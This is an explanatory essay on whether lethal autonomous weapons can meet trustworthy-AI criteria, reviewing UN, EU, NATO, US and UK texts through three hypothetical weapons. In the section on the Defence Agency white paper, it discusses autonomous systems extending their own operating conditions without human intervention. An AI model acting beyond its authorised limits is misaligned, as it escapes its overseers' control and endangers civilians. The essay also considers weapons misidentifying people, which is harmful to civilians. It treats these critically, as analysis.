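# Whether lethal autonomous weapons can meet standards of trustworthy AI

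## Autonomous weapons and the idea of trustworthy AI

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages a target without a human operator intervening. Navies and armies have had some for decades, mostly guns and missiles that defend ships and bases against incoming fire. Newer software can recognise more kinds of target in more kinds of places, and armed forces want to use it. The news agency AFP reported in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that countries are already developing and using autonomous weapons.

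Trustworthy AI is AI that meets published criteria that give people good reason to rely on it, for example that it keeps working when conditions change or that someone is accountable for the harm it does. The term comes from civilian policy and fits weapons awkwardly, because a weapon does harm when it works correctly, an enemy is trying to make it fail, and the people nearest to its effects never agreed to rely on it. Diplomats and defence ministries have still adopted much of the vocabulary. Whether autonomous weapons can meet the criteria depends a good deal on the weapon.

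### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The closest thing to an agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system comes from the Group of Governmental Experts, which works by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss these weapons in Geneva. On 4 September 2026 the Group adopted a report whose paragraph 25 "characterises" such a system but is not legally binding. In November a conference of the treaty's parties ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules because the US and Russia opposed one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

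The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the Group's draft as of that December, covered any combination of weapons and technical parts that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator". Identifying means sorting what the sensors pick up into things that match a target description and things that don't. Selecting means choosing one of the matches, and engaging means applying force to it. The definition doesn't require AI, so a weapon with quite simple software qualifies if it does all three by itself.

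The final version, quoted by the international lawyer Aurel Sari in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), keeps the verbs but now requires the system to be "capable of" the three tasks, and of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". The December draft had no such condition in its main clause, only a rider that kept a system in the class even if someone could use it merely to damage objects or cause injury. South Korea was among the states that wanted the main clause to mention lethal force. Panama objected that humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects their property. Both positions appear in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate on 31 August.

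Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group, softened the effect of the new words before they were adopted. He stated on the record, in a session the UN transcribed, that "capable of" applies to everything after it, including the manner of engagement. The test is therefore whether the system could kill, regardless of what it was designed to do. The loss-of-life clause matters little for judging trustworthiness, because a weapon that strikes the wrong truck has failed whether or not anyone was inside. The broader December idea is therefore more useful for this purpose.

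Someone always tells the weapon what to look for, but the weapon selects the particular target. Suppose a commander tells it to strike radars of a certain type in a certain valley for the next two hours. The commander has approved a description, but which radar the weapon strikes, and whether it strikes a radar at all, depends on what its sensors pick up after launch and how its software sorts the signals. For that reason, the December draft kept a weapon in the class even where a human operator sets the parameters of the target. By contrast, when a gunner locks a missile on to a particular tank and fires, the gunner has chosen the target and the missile only has to reach it.

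The difference matters legally because attackers have a duty to verify their targets. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* shows that military manuals and courts apply this duty to the particular person or object under attack. The Norwegian manual, for example, requires a planned attack to locate "the right person". An attacker can finish verifying before launch if a human picks the target, but not if the machine does, because there is no particular object to verify when the weapon is activated.

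The final text tries to draw this line more finely by excluding from the class weapons that personnel send against a specific target or a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained that the personnel must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular enemy formation. If they name only a category and the system works out which objects in it to strike, the weapon stays in the class. Bangladesh had wanted the phrase "a group of specific targets", so that a human would have chosen each one. Ireland saw a loophole, because the operator's assessment becomes more out of date the longer a weapon operates and the further it ranges. That worry seems justified, since a column of tanks that a commander identified at noon may have ambulances driving in it by three o'clock.

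Remotely piloted drones are often confused with autonomous weapons. A person flies a remotely piloted drone from a distance, watches the video and decides when to fire. *Autonomous Armed Drones and the Challenges to Consensus* contrasts this with an autonomous armed drone, which needs no further human control after activation. Neither has a pilot on board, so the absence of one does not distinguish them. The same aircraft may also offer both modes, and on the Chair's reading of "capable of", a drone with an autonomous mode counts as an autonomous weapon even when a person is piloting it.

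The other is the decision-support system, software that proposes or ranks targets for a human who then decides on the attack. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives the modest example of a camera system that draws its operator's attention to notable objects but cannot act on them. Other systems have a much more direct effect on who is killed. Israel has reportedly used AI-enabled software of this kind to inform targeting in Gaza, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, pointed out that the Group's draft characterisation would not cover it. This exclusion assumes that the human really makes the decision. If an operator approves every suggestion within seconds, the software is still formally excluded, even though the human contributes very little to the decision.

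Sari also finds the final wording unclear about what counts as part of the weapon. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which he reads as those the weapon needs in order to work. Under that wording, a military weather station was not part of a missile battery, because the battery can fire without the station's data. The new phrase, components "operating together", could include a looser network in which one sensor spots a candidate target, an analytical program elsewhere validates it and the nearest launcher fires. The Chair maintained that the meaning had not changed. If Sari is right, a decision-support program may become a component of an autonomous weapon when somebody connects its output to a launcher.

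### The rules that govern an attack

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to every weapon, but its duties fall on states, warring parties and individuals, not machines. Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions contains the fullest statement of its rules on attacks. The United States and Turkey, among others, have not joined the Protocol, but most international lawyers regard the basic rules below as customary law that binds every state.

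Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The rule therefore depends on people's status and actions as much as on their appearance. A man with a rifle may be an enemy soldier, a police officer, a farmer guarding his goats, or an enemy soldier about to surrender.

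Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Someone has to make this judgement before the attack, on the information available, and there is no common measure for comparing civilian harm with military advantage. The judgement can also change over time. Destroying a radar may bring a large military advantage on the night of an air raid and almost none a week later, while the expected harm to the family living next to it stays the same. Using a weapon that recognises the radar perfectly could therefore still break this rule.

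Precautions are the steps attackers must take to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and give warning where circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty is hard to meet when the weapon is already in the air and out of contact.

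### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing people rely on, and either can exist without the other. A warship's crew may trust a gun enough to leave it on automatic and go to dinner even though it isn't trustworthy, particularly after months in which nothing has gone wrong. One common cause of such misplaced trust is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Another crew may switch off a sound gun after one false alarm. A survey of sailors' confidence therefore measures only their trust, and judging whether the gun is trustworthy requires evidence about the gun and the people and procedures around it.

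A claim that a system is trustworthy must specify a task and operating conditions, meaning the stated environment, targets and limits within which engineers designed and tested the system. The same gun may deserve trust against missiles over open sea but be dangerous near an airport. Trustworthiness also depends on who is relying on the system and for what. The captain relies on the gun to fire in time, while passengers on an airliner overhead rely on it not to fire, without having seen the test results.

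Published lists of criteria differ. A group of experts for the European Union drew up seven requirements. In the UN draft of July 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which acts as guardian of humanitarian law, picked out demands for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability; ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep them. Six criteria cover most of the ground, with human control over the use of force as a further condition that many states set beside them:

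- Robustness: how well a system keeps performing when conditions change or someone tries to deceive it.
- Reliability: how consistently it does what it is meant to do under stated conditions.
- Predictability: how far those who use it can foresee what it will do and with what effects.
- Traceability: whether investigators can reconstruct from records how people built, authorised and used it, and what led to an outcome.
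- Explainability: whether a person can get an accurate and usable reason for its output.
- Accountability: whether identifiable people or states have to answer for an outcome and bear consequences for it.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. A weapon that hits the right target in every trial is reliable, but it is not robust if a sheet of painted canvas can fool it. A weapon that consistently misses a fifth of the time is unreliable but fairly predictable. If a weapon stores every frame its camera took, investigators can trace the attack second by second, but they may still be unable to explain why the software labelled a tripod as a mortar. Accountability depends on courts, commanders and governments, so no manufacturer can build it into a weapon.

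None of the criteria replaces the law. A very reliable weapon that someone sends against a crowded market is reliably criminal.

### Three example weapons

General claims about "autonomous weapons" tend to be wrong because the category is so broad. Three weapons, A, B and C, illustrate most of its range.

Weapon A is a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles. The crew switch it on when they expect an attack. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its computer picks out those with the speed and course of an approaching missile, and the gun fires without waiting for an order, because a fast missile leaves a person only seconds to react. The American Phalanx and the Dutch Goalkeeper are real guns of this kind. The US Army has a land-based version of Phalanx, the Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system, which was the subject of a presentation at the expert meeting on which ICRC's *Autonomous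 Weapon Systems* (2016) is based.

In *Increasing Complexity* (2023), the Dutch peace organisation PAX explains why people find older defences like these easier to control. The reasons include a fixed and fairly simple target profile (munitions in the sky), which lets operators understand what might set the weapon off, and a user right beside the weapon, who can notice a change in the surroundings and shut it down. On the Chair's reading, A probably counts as a "lethal" system even though its usual target has nobody inside, because a gun that can track a missile can generally track a manned aircraft as well.

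Weapon B is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. B searches for enemy radars by comparing the radio emissions it receives with a stored library of radar types. Its users set a bounded area and a time limit before launch. The Israeli Harpy works much like this. Once B is launched, none of its users are near it when the surroundings change.

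The choice of target makes up for some of that. Missiles, tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, and the ICRC considers them a significantly lower risk than objects that are military only through their use or location. Its example of the latter is a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while but is carrying civilians again by the time of the strike. A military radar doesn't change roles in this way, but it can stand on the roof of a block of flats, and recognising its signal doesn't reveal who lives underneath.

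Weapon C is a drone that selects individual people in a town. Its users give it a description of enemy fighters, which might combine clothing, weapons and behaviour. It then searches the streets with a camera and attacks people who match. This raises every difficulty in the rule of distinction. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat situations in which using an autonomous weapon against people would not pose a significant risk of violations. It considers wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers to be at risk, as well as civilians. It asked the Group to add a prohibition on such weapons to its draft, and Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's site, renewed the case for one in December.

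The public evidence about C is thin. In the best-known report, from 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya described attacks on retreating fighters by drones and other systems, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, which the panel classed as a lethal autonomous weapon. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a human target by itself in any particular attack. In August 2026 the ICRC was still writing about the dangers of anti-personnel autonomous weapons "if developed". Small armed drones already exist, as does software that detects people in video, but judgements about C have to rest far more on tests of such components, and on argument, than on a combat record.

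### Three separate questions

"Can autonomous weapons be trustworthy?" runs together three questions that call for different kinds of evidence.

Whether the criteria apply to weapons depends on whom the documents that contain them bind. A list that a government wrote for civilian software may exclude the military, and even in the UN talks the vocabulary is in dispute. When the Chair introduced a revised draft on 3 September 2026, he acknowledged that some delegations did not see the terms of paragraph 39, which demands predictability and other qualities, as agreed terms of humanitarian law or as having a shared interpretation (UN transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). A criterion that binds nobody can still be a good one, and people can still assess a weapon against it.

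Judging whether present weapons meet the criteria requires evidence from trials, incident records and combat, much of which governments keep secret. There is no reason to expect the same answer for every weapon. Phalanx's long record of firing at missiles provides evidence about A but almost none about C, although defenders of autonomous weapons sometimes argue as if it applied to both.

Whether any such weapon could meet these standards depends on the kind of obstacle it faces. If C fails because its camera confuses a crutch with a rifle, a better camera or better software may fix that, so we can't infer what is possible from today's error rate. If it fails because weighing civilian lives against military advantage takes human judgement, or because no one can fairly be blamed for what it does, engineering won't help. Critics confuse these two claims about as often as defenders claim more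 from A's record than it supports.

The word "could" is also imprecise, because people can often make a weapon pass by removing the hard cases, as when a crew lets the gun fire only at fast objects over empty sea. In that case, the gun, its limits and the crew who enforce them have earned reliance together, and they may lose it as soon as someone relaxes the limits.

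## European documents on trustworthy AI and their treatment of weapons

No European document both sets out detailed criteria for trustworthy AI and obliges armed forces to apply them to weapons. The Ethics Guidelines of 2019 contain such criteria but are not binding, and the AI Act, which is binding, excludes military systems. The rules of the European Defence Fund mention autonomous weapons by name but apply only to projects the EU funds.

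### The 2019 Ethics Guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, a group of 52 people convened by the European Commission, published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019. The guidelines are voluntary.

The experts said that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical, and robust, both technically and socially. They included robustness because a system can do harm even when everyone involved means well. According to The IT Law Wiki, each of the three components is necessary but none is sufficient. This is a demanding test for a weapon, because good technical performance can't make up for an unlawful attack.

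Below the components come seven requirements, which CSER's *EU ethics guidelines published*, a notice from a Cambridge research centre whose co-founder sat in the group, lists by name. With the main points that the experts put under each, they are:

- Human agency and oversight, including respect for fundamental rights.
- Technical robustness and safety: resilience to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility.
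- Privacy and data governance.
- Transparency: traceability, explainability and openness about a system's limits.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: avoiding unfair bias, making systems accessible, and involving the people they affect.
- Societal and environmental well-being.
- Accountability: auditability, reporting of harm, and redress.

Most of the criteria that people now apply to weapons are already on this list, although predictability has no heading of its own. Other items are hard to apply to weapons. No army will consult the people who live near a target before attacking it, and when a weapon kills someone, only the family can receive redress.

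The experts' draft of December 2018 named four uses of AI as critical concerns, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Working Group Publishes Draft Guidance on AI Ethics*: identifying people without their consent, AI that hides the fact that it is AI, scoring citizens, and lethal autonomous weapons. The final version still listed the weapons among the risks to society, according to Legal Futures' *Ethical impacts from AI "unimaginable", says EU think tank*. Its passage on them warns of an arms race and a loss of human control, and supports a resolution that the European Parliament had passed the year before. But the experts didn't go through the seven requirements to work out which ones an autonomous weapon would fail.

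### The dispute over red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, had wanted something much stronger. He told the journalists Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, that he and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held several workshops and drew up a list that included citizen scoring, automated facial recognition of individuals, covert AI and research on autonomous weapons.

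According to Metzinger, industry representatives then pressed for the term to be removed from the entire document. The final text contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" and instead uses "concerns" and "tensions" between principles that developers should weigh up and document. Four of the group's 52 members were experts in ethics. Companies and their lobby associations held 26 seats, including one held by the aerospace and arms manufacturer Airbus.

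Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC supports this account. She attributes the removal of the term to Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the industry association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment when the journalists asked her about it. Their article also shows that industry was not behind every cut. A passage on long-term risks such as superintelligence was removed too, and the strongest objections to it came from two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, who threatened to leave the group if it stayed.

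Softening the red line on autonomous weapons to a "concern" made very little practical difference, since a red line in a voluntary document wouldn't have stopped any government. The change mattered more in principle, because a red line would have meant that no autonomous weapon is acceptable however well it performs in tests, whereas a "concern" leaves that to evidence and argument. Metzinger's red line was also extremely broad. Taken literally, its ban on research into autonomous weapons would have covered improvements to weapon A, the ship's gun that shoots down missiles, as well as weapon C, the drone that hunts people.

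Metzinger also had a deeper objection, which Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces from his own article. He called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and he warned that good, robust AI would make an unethical government more effective at behaving unethically. His first point is largely a matter of wording, since humans are included if "trustworthy" describes a weapon together with the people and procedures around it. His warning is harder to dismiss, because an army that targets civilians will kill more of them with a more robust weapon.

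Metzinger still considered the Guidelines the best text on the subject in the world. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with him on some unsuccessful drafts, shared his disappointment.

### Parliament's resolutions

The European Parliament had already taken a firmer line on 12 September 2018, when it called for a common EU position on lethal autonomous weapons, an international ban on those that enable strikes without meaningful human control, and the start of negotiations. It recalled this position in a January 2021 resolution on civil and military AI, and in February 2022 it insisted on talks about a binding instrument to prohibit "fully autonomous weapons". Turek (2024), a lawyer at the Parliament, sets out this history in *The European Defence Fund*, which she wrote in a personal capacity for Article 36, an organisation that works to reduce harm from weapons.

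None of the resolutions is binding. They also rest on a single criterion, human control, and word it differently. A crew that stands beside weapon A with a hand near the switch may well have meaningful control over it, so the 2018 ban would probably not cover it. It is unclear whether weapon A is "fully autonomous", because it does fire without an order. A weapon could also meet Parliament's criterion of human control and still be inaccurate, easy to fool and impossible to audit.

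### The exclusions in the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, turned much of the thinking behind the Guidelines into law for civilian systems, with stricter duties for riskier ones. Article 2(3) excludes systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence, or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private contractor.

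Because of the word "exclusively", the Act can still affect some weapons software indirectly, through its civilian versions. Suppose a company sells mountain rescue teams software that finds people in drone video, and an arms manufacturer adapts it for weapon C. The Act can apply to the rescue version but not to the weapon, even if the code is nearly the same.

Recital 24 explains that the Act excludes military and national security uses of AI because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and defence policy has its own rules. The lawmakers added that public international law is the more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. They did not say whether weapons could meet the Act's requirements.

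The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted its own framework convention on AI in 2024. Article 3(4) excludes matters of national defence because the Council's founding Statute of 1949 excludes them from the organisation's work. That limit predates the term "artificial intelligence", so it can hardly reflect a judgment about how AI performs.

The Council's parliamentarians have discussed autonomous weapons despite this limit. As rapporteur for the legal affairs committee, Cottier (2022) examined them under European human rights law in *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*. The final report, from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, called for an international convention and, until states agree on one, at least a non-binding code of conduct.

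### The European Defence Fund

The European Defence Fund pays for joint defence research and development, with a budget of about €9.5 billion for 2021 to 2027. Article 10(6) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021) bars funding for anything that international law prohibits. It also rules out paying to develop lethal autonomous weapons that attack people, unless there is a "possibility for meaningful human control" over which targets they select and engage. It still allows funding for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes".

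All 27 member states voted for the regulation, including some that had opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in international talks. Turek describes the regulation as the first binding international act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons.

The Commission's original proposal addressed the issue only in a recital, which made funding for weapons with no human control over engagement subject to future developments in international law. Parliament then moved the issue into the binding text, with an amendment against weapons that lack meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets. The final clause is narrower than that amendment in three ways, each of which permits something the amendment would have ruled out.

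The clause covers only strikes against humans, so it largely excludes weapon B, which targets radars, although a radar may have a crew. The exception for defensive countermeasures probably covers weapon A. Weapon C arguably offers the "possibility" of human control if its designers include a mode in which an operator approves every strike, even if an army later leaves that mode switched off. The Commission may well read the clause more strictly. Turek recommended that states invite Fund officials to international discussions to explain how they apply the test in practice.

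She also infers from the article's structure that the lawmakers must have thought existing law insufficient. If international law already prohibited weapons without meaningful human control, she argues, the article's first sentence would exclude them and the second would be superfluous. This is plausible but not conclusive, because legislators often spell out something they believe the law already covers. The regulation's recital 10, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476*, also gives respect for existing international obligations as the aim of both exclusions.

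Projects must also pass an ethics check under Article 7. Applicants write a self-assessment, the Commission screens it with help from independent experts, and proposals that raise serious issues get a closer assessment. The Commission must reject any proposal it finds ethically unacceptable. The guidance for applicants draws heavily on the 2019 Guidelines. According to Turek, its principles include human oversight, privacy, transparency, fairness, well-being and accountability, which is the 2019 list without technical robustness. Applicants must state which functions of a weapon will be autonomous and whether its AI could make the weapon indiscriminate.

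These are good questions, but the first to answer them are the applicants, who have an interest in getting the funding. ENAAT (2025), a European network that campaigns against the arms trade, calls the self-assessments a box-ticking exercise and complains that the checks lack transparency. It says several members of Parliament and the European Ombudsman have also raised concerns about transparency. ENAAT points out that the Commission excluded no companies from the 2021 call. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it refers to excluding companies under the EU's general financial rules, not to rejecting projects on ethical grounds.

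However good the checks are, a government can build weapon C with its own money without breaking this regulation, which also does not affect national arms export policy. The Fund expires at the end of 2027. In March 2026, *EDF 2.0* (Taylor, 2026) described the future of EU defence research funding as still unsettled, so the clause will survive only if lawmakers write it into whatever replaces the Fund.

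### The Defence Agency's white paper

The European Defence Agency, which helps EU defence ministries develop equipment together, published *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* in May 2025. It is the most detailed European attempt so far to apply the vocabulary of trustworthy AI to military systems. Volunteers from companies such as Airbus, Thales and MBDA, from universities and from some defence ministries wrote it. They write that all design, testing and use "shall" follow the seven requirements of 2019, but they offer the document as "food for thought" and make clear that its recommendations do not bind member states.

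The European documents do not always adapt the requirements for trustworthy AI to military use. For example, one recommendation is that AI systems should be usable by everyone regardless of age, gender or ability, which makes much less sense for a loitering munition than for a tax website.

The core of the white paper is a table of 45 properties for assessing the risks of AI in defence systems. They include robustness, reliability, predictability, traceability, explainability, accountability and controllability, which the working group takes to include meaningful human control. The table also lists energy efficiency, European sovereignty and hardware capacity. Some definitions are too strict for any machine to satisfy. For example, a robust system must maintain its intended performance "under any circumstances".

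The working group wants buyers to list the system's risks before the critical design review, when the design is due for detailed scrutiny, and to link each risk to one or more of the properties with a metric. The designers build in measures against each risk, testers use the metrics to check whether the measures work, and the stakeholders decide whether they can accept the remaining risk. This is ordinary safety engineering and a sensible way to organise evidence, but the table contains no pass marks. A further problem with weapons is that the buyer accepts the remaining risk while civilians near the target bear much of it.

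The working group harshly criticises other organisations' lists of values, and some of its criticism is fair. It says the lists are abstract, don't help developers when two values conflict, and omit things that matter in defence, such as proportionality. Yet its own 45 properties include neither proportionality nor distinction. A separate recommendation calls for compliance with the Geneva Convention, but the working group hasn't turned the law's central rules about attacks into anything a tester could measure. An engineer could therefore work through the whole table for weapon C without recording how often it mistakes a civilian for a fighter, unless they thought to include this under "accuracy" or "recognition".

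The white paper explains that civilian methods don't transfer easily to military systems because in war an enemy deliberately changes the operating conditions. Engineers certify an airliner's systems for conditions that hardly change. Regulators fix the flight paths and procedures, the weather stays within known limits, and everyone hears about changes well in advance.

In one example, the enemy covers its anti-aircraft missile batteries with vegetation overnight. The recognition software on a fighter aircraft has learned to treat vegetation as background, so it starts to miss the batteries. The air force wants to retrain the software before the next day's mission, but repeating the full testing and approval process could take too long.

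This is a serious problem for any claim that a weapon is trustworthy. If engineers retrain the software overnight, months of trials on the previous version are no longer direct evidence about the new one. Retraining that helps the software find hidden batteries might also make it more likely to mistake ordinary hedges and farm machinery for batteries. The working group proposes a faster, incremental form of approval, in which the authorities formalise a trade-off between the safety of "the system and its users" and the aims of the war. That wording leaves out people on the ground who are not users.

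The same document plays down deception a few pages later. It treats tricks such as painting tanks pink as a remote concern while military AI still struggles with basic tasks like driving cross-country without satellite navigation. The two passages conflict because the working group had many authors. The earlier passage is the better guide for weapons, since an enemy won't wait for the software to mature before trying to fool it.

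**Assurance during operation.** Because nobody can test for every condition in advance, the European Defence Agency expects the balance to shift from development assurance towards runtime assurance. Development assurance is the evidence engineers gather before a system enters service. Runtime assurance means monitoring the system in use and intervening when it behaves in ways its designers did not expect. A monitor might check that the system is still within its operating conditions or that certain statements about its behaviour remain true. It might also switch to a backup, restrict what the system may do, or shut it down.

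A simple monitor could make Weapon B abort if it leaves its area, exceeds its time limit or receives signals unlike any in its library. These safeguards are valuable, and they are simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. But a monitor catches only the errors its checks can detect. If B correctly identifies a radar and a school bus has just parked beside it, every check on the radio signal will come back normal. A munition out of radio contact also needs a way to fail safely by itself after an alarm, because it cannot hand control back to a pilot as an airliner can.

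The white paper treats much of this as a subject for future research. One topic it proposes is when an autonomous system should be allowed to make decisions, or even extend its own operating conditions, without direct human intervention. A weapon that extended its own operating conditions would be fighting outside the limits within which testers had judged it trustworthy, which would undermine their assessment.

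The document covers weapons that select targets in little depth and somewhat inconsistently. In an early chapter, the working group says that AI should support human decisions, not replace them, particularly in military uses. Later, under the heading "No Human-in-the-Loop Cases", it accepts that autonomous systems may be preferable or necessary when time is short or human intervention is impractical, provided there are rigorous ethical guidelines and fail-safe mechanisms. It doesn't say whether this includes attacks on people. It mentions Iron Dome, Israel's missile defence system, and the close defence of ships as current exceptions to human decision-making, and it expects autonomy to increase.

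The document describes meaningful human control as one of the most contentious issues in the field, and cites a warning against treating it as the solution to the moral and practical problems of autonomous weapons. One of its nine use cases concerns a drone operator's control over the targeting and firing of an autonomous weapon. However, none of the fourteen headings in its final recommendations deals with weapons that select their own targets. The document doesn't define such a weapon, set a minimum level of performance for its use by an army, or advise ministries against building any class of weapon.

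Another use case in the European Defence Agency's *Use Cases for AI in Defence Annex* (2025) is a network of radars, cameras and microphones that covers a country's airspace around the clock. AI manages the sensors, and the network detects, classifies and tracks aircraft and instructs weapon stations to neutralise hostile drones. The working group classed this as a decision-support system. If the weapon stations fire on those instructions without a person deciding, however, the network and the stations together make up an autonomous weapon, which is the problem that Aurel Sari raised about the UN definition. The analysis concentrates on sensors dropping out and operators having to cope without them. It doesn't consider whether the network could mistake a light aircraft for a drone while every sensor is working.

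### Whether the exclusions are evidence against weapons

The EU's AI Act exempts military uses of AI. This exemption is too broad to show that lawmakers expected autonomous weapons to fail the Act's standards. It also covers software that schedules repairs for army lorries, which could presumably meet those standards without much trouble.

The official reasons support the same conclusion, since they concern who should make the rules, not whether anyone could follow them. They may hide other reasons. The defence experts write that transparency and accountability have to be balanced against secrecy and rapid decisions, and ministries may well have feared that civilian rules would get in their way. That would be evidence that some civilian rules suit military work poorly, but not that a weapon can't be reliable or that investigators can't reconstruct what it did.

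The EU's limited power over defence is a better explanation, but only a partial one. The Fund regulation rests on treaty articles about industry and research, and *Defense Intelligence Europe*, from the French defence ministry's research institute IRSEM, notes that the regulation doesn't fall directly within defence policy. Lawmakers still used those powers to write a test of human control into binding law, and they could presumably have made funding conditional on reliability or record-keeping standards as well. The EU can therefore set conditions for weapons it helps pay for, but it has much less power over those that member states develop and buy themselves.

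National governments also have political reasons to keep the exemption. According to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice*, Germany regards meaningful human control as a requirement of humanitarian law, while France takes a more flexible approach and has been building its own military AI institutions. Table.Briefings' *AI guidelines* (2026) reported in May that Germany's defence ministry had drawn up its own guidelines on human oversight of autonomous systems. A common European standard would require these governments to settle a disagreement about human control that the exemption lets them avoid.

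Of these texts, the Fund's clause comes closest to a view on what is feasible, and that view is fairly optimistic. The clause bars only those lethal autonomous weapons that lack the possibility of meaningful human control, so the 27 governments that voted for it seem to have assumed that such control is possible for others. The regulation gives no basis for this assumption.

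## United Nations, NATO and national standards for autonomous weapons

The position is much the same outside the EU. Armed forces have promised to follow criteria that resemble the European ones, but no treaty obliges them to, and the strictest rules in force are internal orders that a ministry can rewrite. The UN talks in Geneva came closest to an international standard specifically for weapons. A July 2026 draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. On the last day of the talks, in September, American and Russian diplomats reportedly had the requirement for "predictable" and "reliable" operation deleted.

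### The criteria in existing documents

The parties to the CCW took up the subject in 2013 by calling an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles. Most concern law and people: humanitarian law applies in full, humans stay responsible, and states should review new weapons for legality. The principles cover engineering much less, though states should consider safeguards against hacking and false data, and include risk assessment in design and testing.

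In February 2020, the US Defense Department adopted five principles for its use of AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO's principles of responsible use, from October 2021, follow this list closely but add lawfulness and pair traceability with explainability. The United States then extended the same ideas to more countries through the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not.

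Britain's defence ministry issued the directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, or JSP 936, in November 2024. It turns five principles from a 2022 policy into instructions for staff and requires each part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer to answer for responsible AI. International summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Spain in 2026.

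| Document | Criteria it names | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| CCW guiding principles (2019) | Accountability; protection against hacking and false data, which is one part of robustness | Nobody |
| US Defense Department AI principles (2020) | Reliability, traceability, human responsibility | The department's staff, as policy |
| NATO principles of responsible use (2021) | Reliability (with robustness under it), traceability, explainability, accountability | Nobody in law; the allies made a political commitment |
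| US-led Political Declaration (2023) | Accountability; methods and data that defence staff can audit; tested safety and effectiveness | Nobody in law; endorsing states made a political commitment |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Robustness; performance as anticipated; human judgment over force | The Defense Department |
| Britain's JSP 936 (2024) | Reliability, robustness, accountability; staff must understand outputs | The defence ministry's staff |
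| REAIM summit texts (2023 to 2026) | In the Seoul text: reliability, traceability, explainability, accountability | Nobody |

Nearly all of the lists of principles include accountability or human responsibility, and most include reliability. None explicitly includes predictability, although the American directive comes close by requiring that a weapon function as anticipated. Most armed forces had therefore not yet promised, even in non-binding form, the predictability that the UN drafts called for.

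The principles in the lists can also require less than their names suggest. The American principle of traceability mainly covers how engineers build a system. Staff should understand the technology, and the methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. The manufacturer of weapon C, the drone that hunts people in a town, could satisfy that with good paperwork even if the drone kept no record of what its camera saw before it fired. The principle of reliability is more useful. Both the American and the NATO versions require a system to have explicit, well-defined uses and engineers to test it within those uses throughout its service life, though neither sets a maximum error rate.

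Most of these documents also deal with AI, but a weapon can meet the UN definition of an autonomous weapon without using any. An old ship's gun that picks out fast objects with simple fixed rules may therefore fall outside the AI principles. Perhaps that does little harm with weapon A, whose rules are easy to understand, but a government can't assume its AI policy covers every autonomous weapon it owns.

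Political support for the REAIM texts has weakened. SIPRI records that the organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026. The summit's declaration was only a non-binding political commitment, but Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements* reports that fewer than half of the countries signed it and that both the United States and China abstained. The article attributes this to fear of losing a military advantage.

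### The American directive on autonomy in weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the most detailed rule on autonomous weapons that any major military power has published. The US Defense Department issued it in 2012 and updated it in January 2023. It applies to weapons with autonomous functions whether or not they use AI.

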